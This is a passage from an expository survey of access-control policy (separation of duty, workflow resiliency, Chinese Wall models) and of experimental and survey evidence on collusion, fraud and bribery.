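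Simon and Zurko added history-based separation to remove both restrictions. A person may hold every permission and perform several steps on one item, but may not perform every step on it. A supervisor could therefore enter and verify one invoice and then authorise a different one.

The remaining variant, simple dynamic separation, applies to sessions, the periods during which a user is logged in with certain roles active. For example, a bank employee may belong to both the teller and auditor roles but may not have both active at once. The table is based on the assumption that each step of the invoice task belongs to a separate role and that no two of these roles may be active in the same session.

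| What one employee does | Simple dynamic | Object-based | Operational | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters invoice 1, verifies invoice 2, authorises invoice 3 | Allowed in separate sessions | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Enters and verifies invoice 1; a colleague authorises it | Allowed in separate sessions | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Enters, verifies and authorises invoice 1 | Allowed in separate sessions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

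History-based separation allows everything that the object-based and operational rules allow. It also comes closest to the idea of a completion set, because a person can carry out any part of the set and the system stops only the action that would complete it. But its guarantee is weaker, since it requires only two people for a three-step task, while the object-based rule requires three.

An organisation can write a stricter history rule. In an example from Simon and Zurko, a purchase order needs approval from two different people, neither of whom created it. Either person can approve first, but both must do so after the purchase order is created. Once both have approved it, any member of the two teams can ship it, including its creator. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, considers it unnecessary for such rules to specify the order of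 steps, since a financial application is unlikely to let anybody issue a cheque that nobody has raised.

### Two roles in one session

The simple dynamic rule has caused lasting confusion over terms. The American national standard for role-based access control uses "dynamic separation of duty" for rules that stop a user from activating two roles in the same session. Such a rule does not separate duties, because the user can log out and activate the other role in a new session, as in the case of the engineer who also belongs to Finance.

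More generally, Li and colleagues argue that a rule that applies within a single session cannot cover the whole of a task that requires several people. Each session belongs to one user, so such a task always extends over several sessions. Simon and Zurko also acknowledge that their simple variant lets the same person create an order and approve it later.

Crampton uses different terms again, calling rules "dynamic" if they govern which roles and permissions a user has in use at a given time, and "historical" if they govern what a user does over time, such as both raising and issuing the same cheque. Crampton argues that any scheme for writing separation rules must include the historical kind. A company that buys a product with "dynamic separation of duty" therefore still has to ask whether the product keeps a history of each task.

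Limits on a session do have a use. Li and colleagues trace them to the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program should have only the permissions it currently needs. Suppose a manager unknowingly runs a malicious program that tries to approve its author's purchase order. The program fails if the manager's approver role is inactive, or if the system asks the manager to confirm each approval. In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), three of the standard's original proposers, defend sessions because without them all of a user's roles are always active, which can violate least privilege.

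### Why roles need a history

Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr (2003), in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, argue that no arrangement of roles and sessions could replace the history of users' actions, at least for Nash and Poland's invoices. The standard model covers which roles a user has, which of them are active and what each role permits, but not what the user has done.

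The closest available rule would forbid a user from activating roles that permit two different operations on the same invoice. But the supervisor role alone permits all three operations on every invoice, so nobody could activate it under this rule.

An administrator might try to avoid this by splitting the supervisor role into many smaller ones. With three operations and 1,000 invoices there are 3,000 separate permissions. If there are fewer than 3,000 roles, at least two of these permissions must share a role, which leads to one of two problems:

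- The two permissions concern the same invoice. The role then lets its holder perform two operations on that invoice.
- They concern different invoices. Suppose that one role permits entering invoice 1 and verifying invoice 2. A supervisor should be free to enter invoice 1 and authorise invoice 2. To do so, the supervisor needs the shared role and a role for authorising invoice 2, and the two together also permit verifying and authorising invoice 2.

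The argument applies to every system with fewer roles than permissions. A system with at least as many roles as permissions would need new roles for every invoice, which defeats the purpose of having roles.

Mossakowski and colleagues solve the problem by adding a record of executed operations to the model. In simplified notation, let exec(u, a, x) mean that user u has performed action a on item x. The two rules that depend on history then become short:

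- Object-based: if exec(u, a, x) and exec(u, b, x), then a = b.
- History-based: for every user u and item x, the task includes some action a for which exec(u, a, x) is false.

Other models have a similar gap. *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* (Ammann and Sandhu, 1992) extends another access control model because the original could not handle the voucher rules satisfactorily.

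These are limits on what the models can express, and a company can still keep the history elsewhere. Nash and Poland had already seen a commercial system in which the application itself identified the user and applied the rule. The danger is that a company relies on its role system for a protection that only the application can provide.

### Keeping the record accurate

Nash and Poland propose storing each item's history in a label on the item, with one space for each type of step. A space contains a user's name or one of two markers, "not permitted" or "not yet executed". Before allowing a step, the system checks that the user may perform that type of step, that the item's label allows it and that the user's name appears in no other space. If somebody changes the price after an officer has verified it, the system can clear the officer's name so that somebody has to verify the invoice again.

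Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so difficult that it should be an optional feature at most. Nash and Poland report from experience that their method is simple to build and adds little overhead. This is a practitioner's judgement made without a measured comparison, but the check is clearly small.

Making sure the recorded names are right is harder. Sandhu required systems to record user identities "with guaranteed correctness", and noted that commercial products of the time, such as IBM's RACF, could not do so. Someone who performs a step outside the system can still pass the next check, because the history doesn't include their name. Anyone who can edit the history can also remove a name from it.

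Some gaps in separation of duty are tolerable. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, with several thousand units in use, that financial institutions used to authenticate payment instructions. Two officers from separate teams had to approve each instruction with their passwords, but the clerks who typed it in never identified themselves, so the device could not stop officers from approving instructions they had typed themselves. Auditors accepted this because the officers were responsible for the clerks' accuracy and a second officer still had to approve.

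A more serious problem is that one person with several accounts can get past this check, as they can with a static policy. Simon and Zurko let administrators group all of a user's accounts, but concede that their system cannot guarantee that the group is complete, so administrators have to establish that by other means. The user's history is reliable only if their accounts are linked correctly. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu warn that if a system allows only one active role at a time, people may end up with a separate account for each role, and that this causes problems for both separation of duty and accountability.

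Two users may also be unlikely to check each other's work. Ahn and Sandhu (1999), in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, give the example of a company that does not want one member of a family to approve a purchase order that another prepared. The system can enforce such a rule only if someone records who is related to whom.

### When nobody is left for the last step

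A separation rule can also stop honest work halfway. Suppose only Tom and Dick are in the office. Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it. Tom cannot issue the cheque because he prepared the voucher, and Dick, who could otherwise stand in as a clerk, cannot issue it because he approved the voucher. The rule requires a different person for each of the three steps, so two people cannot finish the work however they divide it. The office must wait for a third person or relax the rule. Under history-based separation, Tom could both prepare the voucher and issue the cheque, but then two people could commit a fraud that previously required three.

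*Results in Workflow Resiliency* describes a workflow that nobody can complete as a denial of service, and it has the same effect on the office as a system failure. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, observe that people can then finish the workflow only by violating the policy.

Work can get stuck even when there are enough people, if they take the steps in the wrong combination. Suppose Dick, the only supervisor, prepares a voucher while Tom and Harry are at lunch. When they return, there are three people for three steps, but nobody can approve the voucher, because Dick can't approve one he prepared. If Dick had waited for Tom to prepare it, the office could have finished the job.

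Sandhu offers the same remedy as Nash and Poland, taken from paper forms, on which one person can cross out a signature and another can sign instead. Tom takes over responsibility for preparing the voucher, his name replaces Dick's, and Dick can then approve it. This preserves separation only if Tom really examines the voucher. If he signs as a favour, Dick has in effect approved his own work, even though the history shows two people. But Nash and Poland warn that without this flexibility, staff who cannot get their work done will borrow one another's passwords, and the history will then record the wrong person.

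A system could avoid dead ends by checking, before each step, whether the available people can still finish the task. Crampton attributes a version of this idea to Bertino and colleagues and doubts that it would scale to large applications. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li (2007) proved that the check is NP-complete even if the only rules require different people for certain pairs of steps. This makes it about as hard in general as the coNP-complete checks on static policies. The problem includes graph colouring as a special case, where the points of a graph must be coloured so that no two connected points match. Steps correspond to points, people to colours, and each rule connects two steps.

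The puzzle is hard when there are many more points than colours, but a company usually has far more employees than a task has steps. Wang and Li use this to shorten the search. If a task has s steps and at least s people may perform a particular step, the computer can leave that step until last, because the other steps can use up at most s − 1 of those people. It has to search only the steps for which fewer than s people are eligible, which leaves at most sˢ combinations, however many people the company employs. That is 27 for the voucher and 3,125 for a task with five steps. Crampton therefore seems too pessimistic about short tasks with simple rules, though a task with ten steps could produce 10 billion combinations.

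The shortcut fails when rules depend on other relationships, such as family ties, because a person who is free may still be ineligible. Trying every way to assign 1,000 employees to five steps would mean checking 10¹⁵ possibilities. Wang and Li expect that better search methods could still handle practical cases.

An assignment of people to steps may fail if someone becomes unavailable partway through the task. In Wang and Li's main example, a university submits a grant proposal in five steps. Four different people must perform the first four, and the account manager who reviews the budget must also submit the proposal. If that manager falls ill after the review, no other account manager can take over the submission.

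Wang and Li define three levels of resiliency against absences. In each, the task must remain possible despite a given number of missing people:

- Static resiliency covers people who are absent before the task begins.
- Decremental resiliency also covers people who leave while it is under way and do not return.
- Dynamic resiliency covers a different set of absentees at each step, since people may come and go.

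Each level is at least as demanding as the one before. Checking any of them is computationally hard in general, and the last two are probably harder to check than the first. These two resemble a game in which one player assigns the steps and an opponent removes staff before each move.

For the voucher, one possible absence raises the minimum staff from three people to four, two of whom must be supervisors. Tom, Harry, Dick and Jerry are enough at all three levels, but only if the office keeps both supervisors off a voucher until it is ready for approval. If Dick prepares a voucher while a clerk is free to do it, and Jerry then goes home, nobody can approve it.

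## Chinese Wall policies

Dynamic separation of duty restricts who may take the next step in a task based on who took the earlier ones. A Chinese Wall policy similarly restricts what a party may read based on what it has already read. Both need a record of past actions, as Crampton and Sellwood observe in *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2018).

Chinese Wall policies come from finance. A firm that advises several companies must keep an analyst who knows one client's private plans from advising that client's competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce. British law at the time backed the Stock Exchange's requirement for such walls, and correctly implementing one gave a firm a defence against certain criminal charges.

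### The read rule

Brewer and Nash arrange a firm's information in three levels. The lowest level consists of objects, which are files that each concern one company. All the objects about one company form a company dataset. The datasets of competing companies form a conflict class, and a party may see only one dataset in each class. The business sectors in stock exchange listings could serve as the classes.

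The system records every object that each analyst has opened. Let D(o) be the dataset of an object o, and C(o) its conflict class. An analyst may open o if, for every object o′ that the analyst has already opened:

D(o′) = D(o) or C(o′) ≠ C(o)

Each object a person has already opened must concern the same company as the new one or belong to a different class. Suppose a firm advises Bank A, Bank B and Oil Company A. The two banks form one class, and the oil company belongs to another. John and Jane are new analysts who haven't opened any objects yet.

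| Request | Already opened by that analyst | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| John opens Bank A | Nothing | Allowed |
| John opens Oil Company A | Bank A | Allowed |
| John opens Bank B | Bank A, Oil Company A | Refused |
| John opens another Bank A file | Bank A, Oil Company A | Allowed |
| Jane opens Bank B | Nothing | Allowed |
| Jane opens Oil Company A | Bank B | Allowed |
| Jane opens Bank A | Bank B, Oil Company A | Refused |

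John could have opened either bank's files first, because his history was still empty, so neither choice could conflict with it. If he had started with Bank B, the system would have refused him Bank A. Once he has opened one bank's files, he can never open the other's, because the rule does not make old entries in his history expire.

Brewer and Nash prove that an analyst can see at most one dataset in each conflict class. Suppose John had opened Bank A's dataset and then Bank B's, which is in the same class. When he requested Bank B's, his history would already have contained an object from Bank A's. The rule forbids access in that case, so the system would have refused his request.

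The rule that an analyst may see only one company in each class also sets a minimum number of staff. If the largest class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts. Five are enough if a manager plans the assignments, for example by spreading the analysts across the companies in every class, but may not be enough if the analysts choose for themselves. In an example from Brewer and Nash, five analysts each serve a different car maker but all choose to open Oil Company A. None of them may then open Oil Company B, so the firm has to hire a sixth analyst.

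### The indirect leak

The read rule alone does not keep the two banks' information apart. Suppose John may read the files of Bank A and Oil Company A, and Jane may read those of Bank B and Oil Company A. If John copies private information from Bank A's files into Oil Company A's, Jane can read it there. She can then learn private information about both banks, although neither analyst has opened a forbidden dataset.

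Brewer and Nash prevent this with a second rule, for writing. An analyst may write to an object only if the read rule allows access to it and the analyst cannot read company information in any other dataset. John has opened both Bank A and Oil Company A, so he may no longer write to either. Brewer and Nash prove in their last theorem that company information then stays within its own dataset.

The write rule would prevent a similar leak by an AI agent. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to read a document cleared for partners, read a confidential internal report, and send an outside partner a summary of both. Each read looks safe, but under the rule the agent could not send the partner anything after reading the internal report.

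Analysts still need to compare companies, so Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised data, which is disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. All sanitised data goes into a single dataset, the only one in its conflict class. Everyone may therefore read it, and reading it does not affect what anyone may write.

Brewer and Nash assume that sanitising works, but acknowledge that it needs enough data to stop readers from working out the source. For example, if the sanitised dataset gives the average profit of only two banks, John, who knows Bank A's profit, can double the average and subtract Bank A's profit to get Bank B's. The write rule also prevents any analyst who has read a bank's files from adding to the sanitised dataset, so the firm needs a trusted person or program that is exempt from the rule.

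### People and the programs they run

The write rule blocks legitimate work as well as leaks. Sandhu (1992) points out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that an analyst who has read one company's dataset can write only to that dataset, and cannot even post on a public notice board. An analyst who has read two companies' datasets cannot write at all. Once John takes on a second client, he can read files but cannot save a report about either company. The rule would stop the shop's customer service agent from emailing customer records to a stranger, but also from replying to a customer about her own order.

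Sandhu argues that the rule's limits on writing should apply to each program and not to John himself. If John wants to tell Jane about Bank A, he can telephone her, and no rule inside the computer will prevent it. But the computer can prevent a leak by a Trojan horse, a malicious program hidden in software that John uses, which might copy Bank A's data into the oil company's file without his knowledge.

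In Sandhu's version, John chooses at login which of his clients a session will cover, and every program he starts in that session gets the same label. A label has one position for each conflict class, and each position contains one company or is blank. A program may read a file if the program's label includes every company in the file's label. In the strict form shown in the table, a program may write only to files with the same label.

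| John's session | Programs can read | Programs can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public files | Public files |
| Bank A | Public and Bank A files | Bank A files |
| Oil Company A | Public and Oil Company A files | Oil Company A files |
| Bank A and Oil Company A | All of these, and joint files about both | Joint files only |

John can now write reports for both clients, in separate sessions. A Trojan horse in the oil company session cannot read Bank A's files. A Trojan horse in the joint session can read them but can write only to joint files. Jane cannot open a joint file, because that would add Bank A to her history, which already contains Bank B.

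The system still keeps one reading history for John across all his sessions, since otherwise he could read Bank A's data in one session and Bank B's in the next. Brewer and Nash similarly warn against treating each program a person uses as a separate party. Sandhu also assumes that every person has exactly one identity in the system, and adds that a consultant who has already seen confidential data elsewhere should start with that exposure on record.

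*FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (Bolshakov and Reshetova, 2007) describes how to apply the scheme in an ordinary operating system. In its example, a consultant called Mary starts with a single login for public information. She gets a second when she begins work for Bank A, and a third, covering both clients, when she also takes on Oil Company B. While she uses the third login, she can read public documents about either industry but cannot change them. To edit one, she has to log out and log in again with fewer rights.

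An employee remembers what she learned in earlier sessions, and the firm trusts her with it. An AI agent's memory is stored in the computer system, so a designer has to decide how to label it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), an agent's working memory takes on the restrictions of the personal data it has read, and these restrictions limit where the agent may write. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that labelling a whole session by everything it has read makes most of the agent's memory unusable, so it labels individual memory items instead.

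### Whether ordinary security labels are enough

Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard model of military security, could not represent their policy correctly. Its rules compare a user's clearance with the labels on a file, and what the user has already read has no effect. An administrator could still imitate a Chinese Wall by limiting each analyst to a fixed set of non-competing companies. With three classes of three competing companies each, 27 such sets include one company from every class.

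Analysts would then lose their free choice of client, much as employees do under static separation of duty. The fixed sets would also not help when plans changed. If Jane fell ill and John had to take over one of her clients, a manager would need to know whether John had already opened a competitor's files, and a list of what he is permitted to open would not show that.

Sandhu disputes the claim by arranging the labels as a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both. The labels for Bank A and Oil Company A combine into a joint label, but those for Bank A and Bank B combine into a top label that no user or program ever receives. Nobody can therefore open a file that mixes the two banks' data. Each user starts with a blank label, which grows as the user reads about more companies, and the system blocks any read that would raise it to the top label.

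Once the labels are in place, the Bell-LaPadula rules control what each program reads and writes. But the growing label records what the user has read, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Sandhu shows that ordinary labels can express the policy, and Brewer and Nash were right that fixed clearances cannot enforce it without such a record.

### Write access that disappears

Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, checked the original model with two programs that verify proofs. They emphasise that the model can take write access away, a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose John has opened only Bank A, and can read and write its files. When he opens Oil Company A, he loses write access to Bank A and does not gain write access to Oil Company A.

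The original paper also left unclear whether permission to write includes permission to read. Capozucca and colleagues found that researchers disagree about this, and so did they. If writing includes reading, John's first write to Bank A counts as opening it. Otherwise, his access goes through three phases:

- Before he has read any company's files, he can add his own notes to any dataset.
- After he reads Bank A, he can write only to Bank A.
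- After he also reads Oil Company A, he can only read.

A company's information stays in that company's dataset under either interpretation. In the first phase, John can write only what he knew before he started, so he has no client secrets to leak.

In the original model, the system has to check John's reading history every time he writes. Capozucca and colleagues propose keeping a separate list of his current write permissions, which is quicker to check. When he asks to open a second company's files, the system can either refuse, so that he keeps his write access, or let him read them and delete the write permissions that would now be unsafe. They suggest warning John first, because he might choose not to open the oil company's files if doing so would stop him from finishing his report on the bank.

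A system that did neither would allow the indirect leak again. John could obtain permission to write to the oil company's file, then open Bank A and use the old permission to copy the bank's data into that file. When the researchers added a version of the read operation with this fault, the software reported that the operation broke the write rule. An implementation that checks write permissions only when it grants them would have the same fault.

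Capozucca and colleagues confirmed all four of the original theorems after tightening some of them. The theorem about one dataset per class lacked an explicit premise, that the system had followed the read rule up to that point. The theorem about leaks was harder to repair because Brewer and Nash never defined information flow. Capozucca and colleagues define a flow as a chain in which someone reads one object and then writes to another, someone reads that second object and writes to a third, and so on. They proved that no such chain can carry company information out of its dataset. T. Y. Lin had argued in 1989 that the original proof contained a major flaw, and *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* repeats that criticism. The machine-checked version gives much better grounds for trusting the rules, provided that the software enforcing them behaves like the model.

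### Conflicts that do not form classes

Lin also criticizes the conflict classes. Each dataset belongs to exactly one class, and everything in a class conflicts with everything else in it. This makes conflict transitive, so if X conflicts with Y, and Y with Z, X must also conflict with Z. Capozucca and colleagues give a counterexample in which an author has a conflict of interest with each of two readers, while the readers have none with each other.

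The same thing happens in business. Suppose a conglomerate owns a bank and an oil company, so it competes with both Bank A and Oil Company A, which do not compete with each other. If the analysts' firm puts all three in one class, no analyst can serve both Bank A and Oil Company A, although that would be harmless. If it puts the conglomerate in a class with Bank A only, an analyst can advise both the conglomerate and Oil Company A, even though the two compete.

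Lin proposed listing conflicts between particular datasets instead. This makes the read rule simpler. John may open a dataset if it doesn't conflict with any he has already opened. Capozucca and colleagues report that this idea is now widely accepted, and that a Unix version of the policy stores the conflicts in a table. Their own proofs cover only the original classes.

A list of particular conflicts also allows a more permissive rule for writing. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) lets the conflicts change as people write. If John reads Bank A's file and then writes in the oil company's file, the system could treat the oil company as in conflict with Bank B from then on, so an analyst who serves Bank B can no longer open the oil company's file. Conflict classes cannot express this, because the oil company now conflicts with Bank B but not with Bank A.

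The disadvantage is that one person's work can restrict another's. If Jane has already opened both Bank B and the oil company, the system must either refuse John's write or take away some of her access. Capozucca and colleagues observe that such rules make the whole system more restrictive over time and raise the question of whose work should take priority.

### Two items, but never all three

A Chinese Wall forbids pairs, whether the conflicts form classes or a list. Forbidding pairs works for competing banks, because an analyst who knows two banks' plans already has a conflict of interest. It is less suited to composite harm, because a completion set may have three or more members, any two of which are harmless together.

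*Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who studies medical trial data and may need to know the participants' physical characteristics. A participant's height, age and weight together may be enough to identify them, so a suitable policy lets the researcher learn any two of the three.

A Chinese Wall could protect the participants either by putting height, age and weight in one conflict class, which forbids all three pairs, or by listing a single conflict, such as age and weight. The table compares both options with the "any two" rule. Each researcher starts with an empty history.

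| Request | One conflict class | Only age and weight conflict | Any two, never all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 opens height | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researcher 1 opens age | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researcher 1 opens weight | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Researcher 2 opens age | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Researcher 2 opens weight | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
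| Researcher 2 opens height | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

All three policies prevent either researcher from seeing the full set. The single class allows each only one item. The single conflict works as well as the "any two" rule for the first researcher, but the second, who wants age and weight, gets age and height instead.

Changing which pairs a policy forbids doesn't avoid this problem, because forbidding any pair blocks a combination that is harmless by itself, while forbidding none lets a researcher open all three items.

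The loss of harmless combinations grows with the size of the completion set. If five items are harmful only when all are combined, there are 30 harmless combinations of one to four items. Putting all five in one conflict class blocks 25 of these, leaving only the single items. Listing a conflict between only two items blocks the seven that include both. An "any four" rule, which allows up to four of the items, blocks none of the 30.

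For completion sets of any size, a party may open an item unless the party would then have opened every item in some completion set. When every completion set is a pair, this rule is the Chinese Wall with Lin's list of conflicts. Like history-based separation of duty, it stops only the action that would complete the set.

Sandhu's lattice can also represent this rule. Each label would list the items a user has opened, and the label listing all three would be the top label, which no user receives.

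The looser rule gives less protection if people cooperate. Under "any two", two researchers who pool what they know can identify a participant, while it takes three under the single conflict class. An organisation that worries more about cooperation than about lost work might reasonably prefer the stricter policy.

As with static separation of duty, someone has to list the harmful sets in advance, which gets harder as the sets get larger. Among 100 datasets there are 4,950 pairs to consider and 161,700 groups of three.

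### Checking programs against the rule

A record of which items a researcher opens can also miss facts the researcher infers from them. Somebody who knows a participant's height and body mass index can calculate the participant's weight without opening it. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore say that a set of queries reveals the answer to another query if any two databases that give the same answers to the set must also give the same answer to the other query.

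Ahmadian and colleagues use this idea in a tool called DIVERT, which checks whether a program that queries a database could break the policy, before the program is run. Earlier tools for database programs could not express policies such as "one or the other, but not both" and wrongly rejected safe programs. DIVERT has been demonstrated on a set of test programs and a few realistic uses, so it is still unknown how often it would block legitimate programs in practice.

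Checking a program in advance is harder than keeping a history, because the checker does not know which choice the program will make. *Renaming or Tightness* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a summary that draws on one client's file or a competitor's, but never both. A report generator copies the summary into a header and a table. The report is safe because both copies come from the same summary and therefore from the same client.

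Many natural designs for a checker would reject this program. The checker labels both the header and the table "client 1 or client 2". When it combines the two labels, it has to allow for a header about client 1 and a table about client 2, because the labels don't record that the copies share a source. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens in every checker of a broad class, and that for policies like this one, the checker can't guarantee anything once the summary is used a second time.

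They fix this by recording where each result came from and applying the policy's labels only at the end. The checker then detects that the header and the table both depend on the same summary, merges their records, and determines that the report reveals at most one client's data.

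## How collusion defeats divided duties in organisations

A rule that requires k people for a task only stops groups smaller than k from finishing it. If A, B and C from the purchasing example all agree to a fraud, each performs only permitted steps, and the payment still goes through. A history of the order would not help, because it would correctly list three different names. A Chinese Wall has the same limit, because it cannot stop the analysts John and Jane from sharing notes over lunch.

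Such a rule does force a dishonest employee to find accomplices, provided the k names belong to k different people. Angelovski and colleagues (2024) describe a bank cashier who would prefer to swindle the bank alone but needs help to get customer details and to create and approve the payments. The cashier has to approach a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt.

How much protection divided duties give depends on whether people decide independently. Suppose one employee in ten would go along with a fraud. If each decides alone and nobody chooses their partners, the chance that everyone needed is willing falls from 10% for one person to 1% for two and 0.1% for three. But if colleagues can sound each other out, someone planning a fraud only has to find a partner among the one in ten who are willing. If colleagues can also persuade each other, requiring a second person may add very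 little protection.

### The 2026 fraud study

Much of the data on fraud by employees comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners answered an online survey about the largest such fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

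| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 | $27,000 |

The median loss rises steeply with the number of people involved, but the ranges overlap a good deal. A quarter of the frauds by one person cost at least $250,000, twice the median loss for frauds by two people. The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three groups, so the larger groups typically took money faster.

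ACFE suggests that collusion raises losses partly because several people can get around controls more easily. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because large frauds may take more people to carry out. Asking for each examiner's largest case also skews the sample towards large frauds.

The 49% of cases with several perpetrators also do not measure how often collusion defeated separation of duty. The other participants were employees in 48% of cases, vendors in 29% and customers in 11%. An employee who approves a supplier's inflated invoice in return for a share of the money has an accomplice, but the supplier holds none of the permissions that a separation rule divides. In many cases there may have been no working separation to defeat. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, and an override of existing controls in another 19%.

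The survey's most important omission is fraud that never happened. If the cashier gives up because no colleague will help, examiners have no case to report. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds, which may include the best-organised conspiracies. It therefore shows that collusion is common among the frauds that examiners find, and expensive when it occurs, but not how much fraud separating duties prevents.

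### Pairs who lie together

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw A's report, then rolled a second die and reported a number. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

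Player B is like a second signatory, since player A's inflated report earns nothing unless B reports the same number. Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5%. When 36 other participants each played both roles alone, they reported matches in 55%. Adding a second person therefore increased lying, although that person had no duty to check the first.

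Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen if they reported honestly. Five of the A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners matched them every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five B players reported a match every time. Weisel and Shalvi interpret a partner's open lying as an invitation to join in, but each player saw the other's reports, so each could have influenced the other.

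How the players were paid had a large effect on how often their numbers matched. When B received a fixed €1 per round, matches fell to about 42%. Giving A the fixed payment instead had a similar effect, even though B still decided whether the numbers matched. A repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom again found fewer matches when B's pay was fixed, and doubling the stakes did not change how often people lied.

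*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 tasks that measure joint dishonesty. Leib later wrote that such dishonesty is contagious, and that groups behave more honestly when they believe their lies harm somebody. An employee who defrauds a large company may easily believe that nobody gets hurt.

### Whether two officials are harder to bribe

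Many anti-corruption bodies recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business together. If one official would accept a given bribe with probability p, two such officials deciding independently would both accept with probability p × p. This is never larger than p, so the principle cannot make bribery more likely when decisions are independent.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and pay 4 units to deliver a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the public 24. In some sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still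 disagreed, the honest option took effect. Each group stayed together for ten rounds.

Bribery succeeded in 25% of possible deals with a single official. Adding a second official raised the rate to 47% when each received the full bribe and to 42% when they had to split it, even though either official could have blocked any deal.

Part of the explanation is that a deal counted as successful only if the briber received the favour. An official who thinks only of the current round does best by keeping the bribe and delivering nothing, so some deals with single officials failed because the official cheated the briber. Schikora argues that pairs were better at working out that a reliable corrupt relationship would earn them more over ten rounds. Two officials could therefore be more useful to a briber than one, even if neither was less honest than a person deciding alone. The result might be different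 for a one-off bribe.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, so that two bribers had to agree before they could pay an official. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Frank and colleagues (2015) used groups of three as both bribers and officials, in China and Germany, and found no reduction in corruption.

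*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) examines whether communication explains these conflicting results. Participants could talk in the two experiments where the principle failed, but not in the one where it sometimes worked. In Horten's experiment, with 177 participants, a firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. A computer randomly formed new groups in each of five rounds. In some sessions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

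| Response to an offered bribe | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepts | 50% | 52% |
| Both officials accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both officials reject | 25% | 38% |
| The officials disagree | 50% | 21% |

Without chat, joint acceptance was almost exactly the 25% expected if two officials each accept half the time and decide independently. With chat, individuals were no more willing to accept, but the two officials agreed far more often. Horten observed joint acceptance in 41% of cases, well above the 27% or so that independent decisions would have produced. Chat also produced more joint refusals, but these added no protection because a single refusal was enough to block the bribe.

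This is weak evidence on its own. Horten wrote the study as a student seminar paper, participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The statistical test also treated every offer as independent, although the same officials decided repeatedly. But the result offers a simple explanation for why the larger experiments had conflicting results. It also suggests that the four-eyes principle is weakest in ordinary offices, where colleagues talk all day.

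### Rotation and random pairing

Rotation moves people between jobs so that the same few do not share a sensitive task for years. A dishonest employee has to recruit a new accomplice after each move, and may approach somebody honest. The newcomer may also notice something odd in the records they inherit. Mandatory holidays have a similar effect, because a colleague has to take over the absent employee's work. In the ACFE study, frauds by people who refused to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases.

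Random pairing changes partners for each piece of work. Suppose ten clerks handle payments, every payment needs two of them, and two clerks have agreed to steal. If they can choose to work together, every fake invoice gets through, but if the computer picks the second clerk at random, it picks the accomplice one time in nine on average.

A clerk who learns the partner's name before entering an invoice can hold back a fake one until the accomplice is drawn, which will happen about ten times in 90 invoices. If the computer draws the partner only after the clerk has submitted the invoice, eight out of nine fake invoices will go to an honest colleague, who still has to recognise them as fake.

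Random pairing also works less well if the partners can talk before they decide. In Horten's game, officials had a new partner in every round, but half a minute of chat still raised joint acceptance. Schikora kept the same officials together throughout, but the two games differ too much for a comparison to show how much random pairing helps. A system could hide the partners' names from each other until both have decided. In a firm with three employees, though, everyone would know who the others were, and there would be few people to rotate.

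### Surprise audits and reporting a colleague

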